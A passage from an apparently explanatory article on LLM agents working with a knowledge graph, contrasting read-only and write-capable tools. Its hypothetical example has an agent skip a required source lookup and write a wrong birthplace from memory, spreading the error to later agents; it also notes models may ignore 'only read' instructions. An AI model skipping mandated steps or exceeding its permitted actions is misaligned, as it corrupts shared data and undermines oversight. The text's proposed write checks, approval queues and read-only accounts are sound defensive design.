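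A developer should therefore test a procedure before enforcing it in code, because every run has to follow an enforced procedure, even a bad one. A model may ignore bad advice and still succeed, as some of the programming agents did.

### Tools that can change the graph

When an agent has read-only tools, a departure from the procedure usually spoils only one answer. The graph doesn't change, so someone can find the error in the log and run the search again. The answer may still do harm if a person acts on it, and the agent can reveal private data, but the mistake can't spread to other agents through the graph.

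An agent with write access can depart from its procedure and leave an error in the graph for later agents to retrieve. Suppose it is asked to fill in Spielberg's missing birthplace from a reliable source. It skips the lookup and writes "Cleveland" from memory, when the correct answer is Cincinnati. The next agent follows every instruction, retrieves "Cleveland" and reports it. The second agent's log shows no departure from the procedure, so nobody can find the first agent's departure without tracing the fact back to the run that added it.

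When an agent can edit the graph, checking its final answer is too late, because it has already made its changes. The software has to check each write before carrying it out. It could require a source for every new triple and queue the change for approval. It should also record which run proposed the change and keep the old value, so that someone can undo the change. A person may still approve a plausible mistake, and reviewing thousands of changes would be slow.

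For agents that only answer questions, the simplest protection is a database account without permission to write. This matters most when the model writes whole queries, because a Cypher query can delete or change facts as well as find them. The model may not follow an instruction to "only read from the graph", but the account blocks changes even if the model writes a command to make them.
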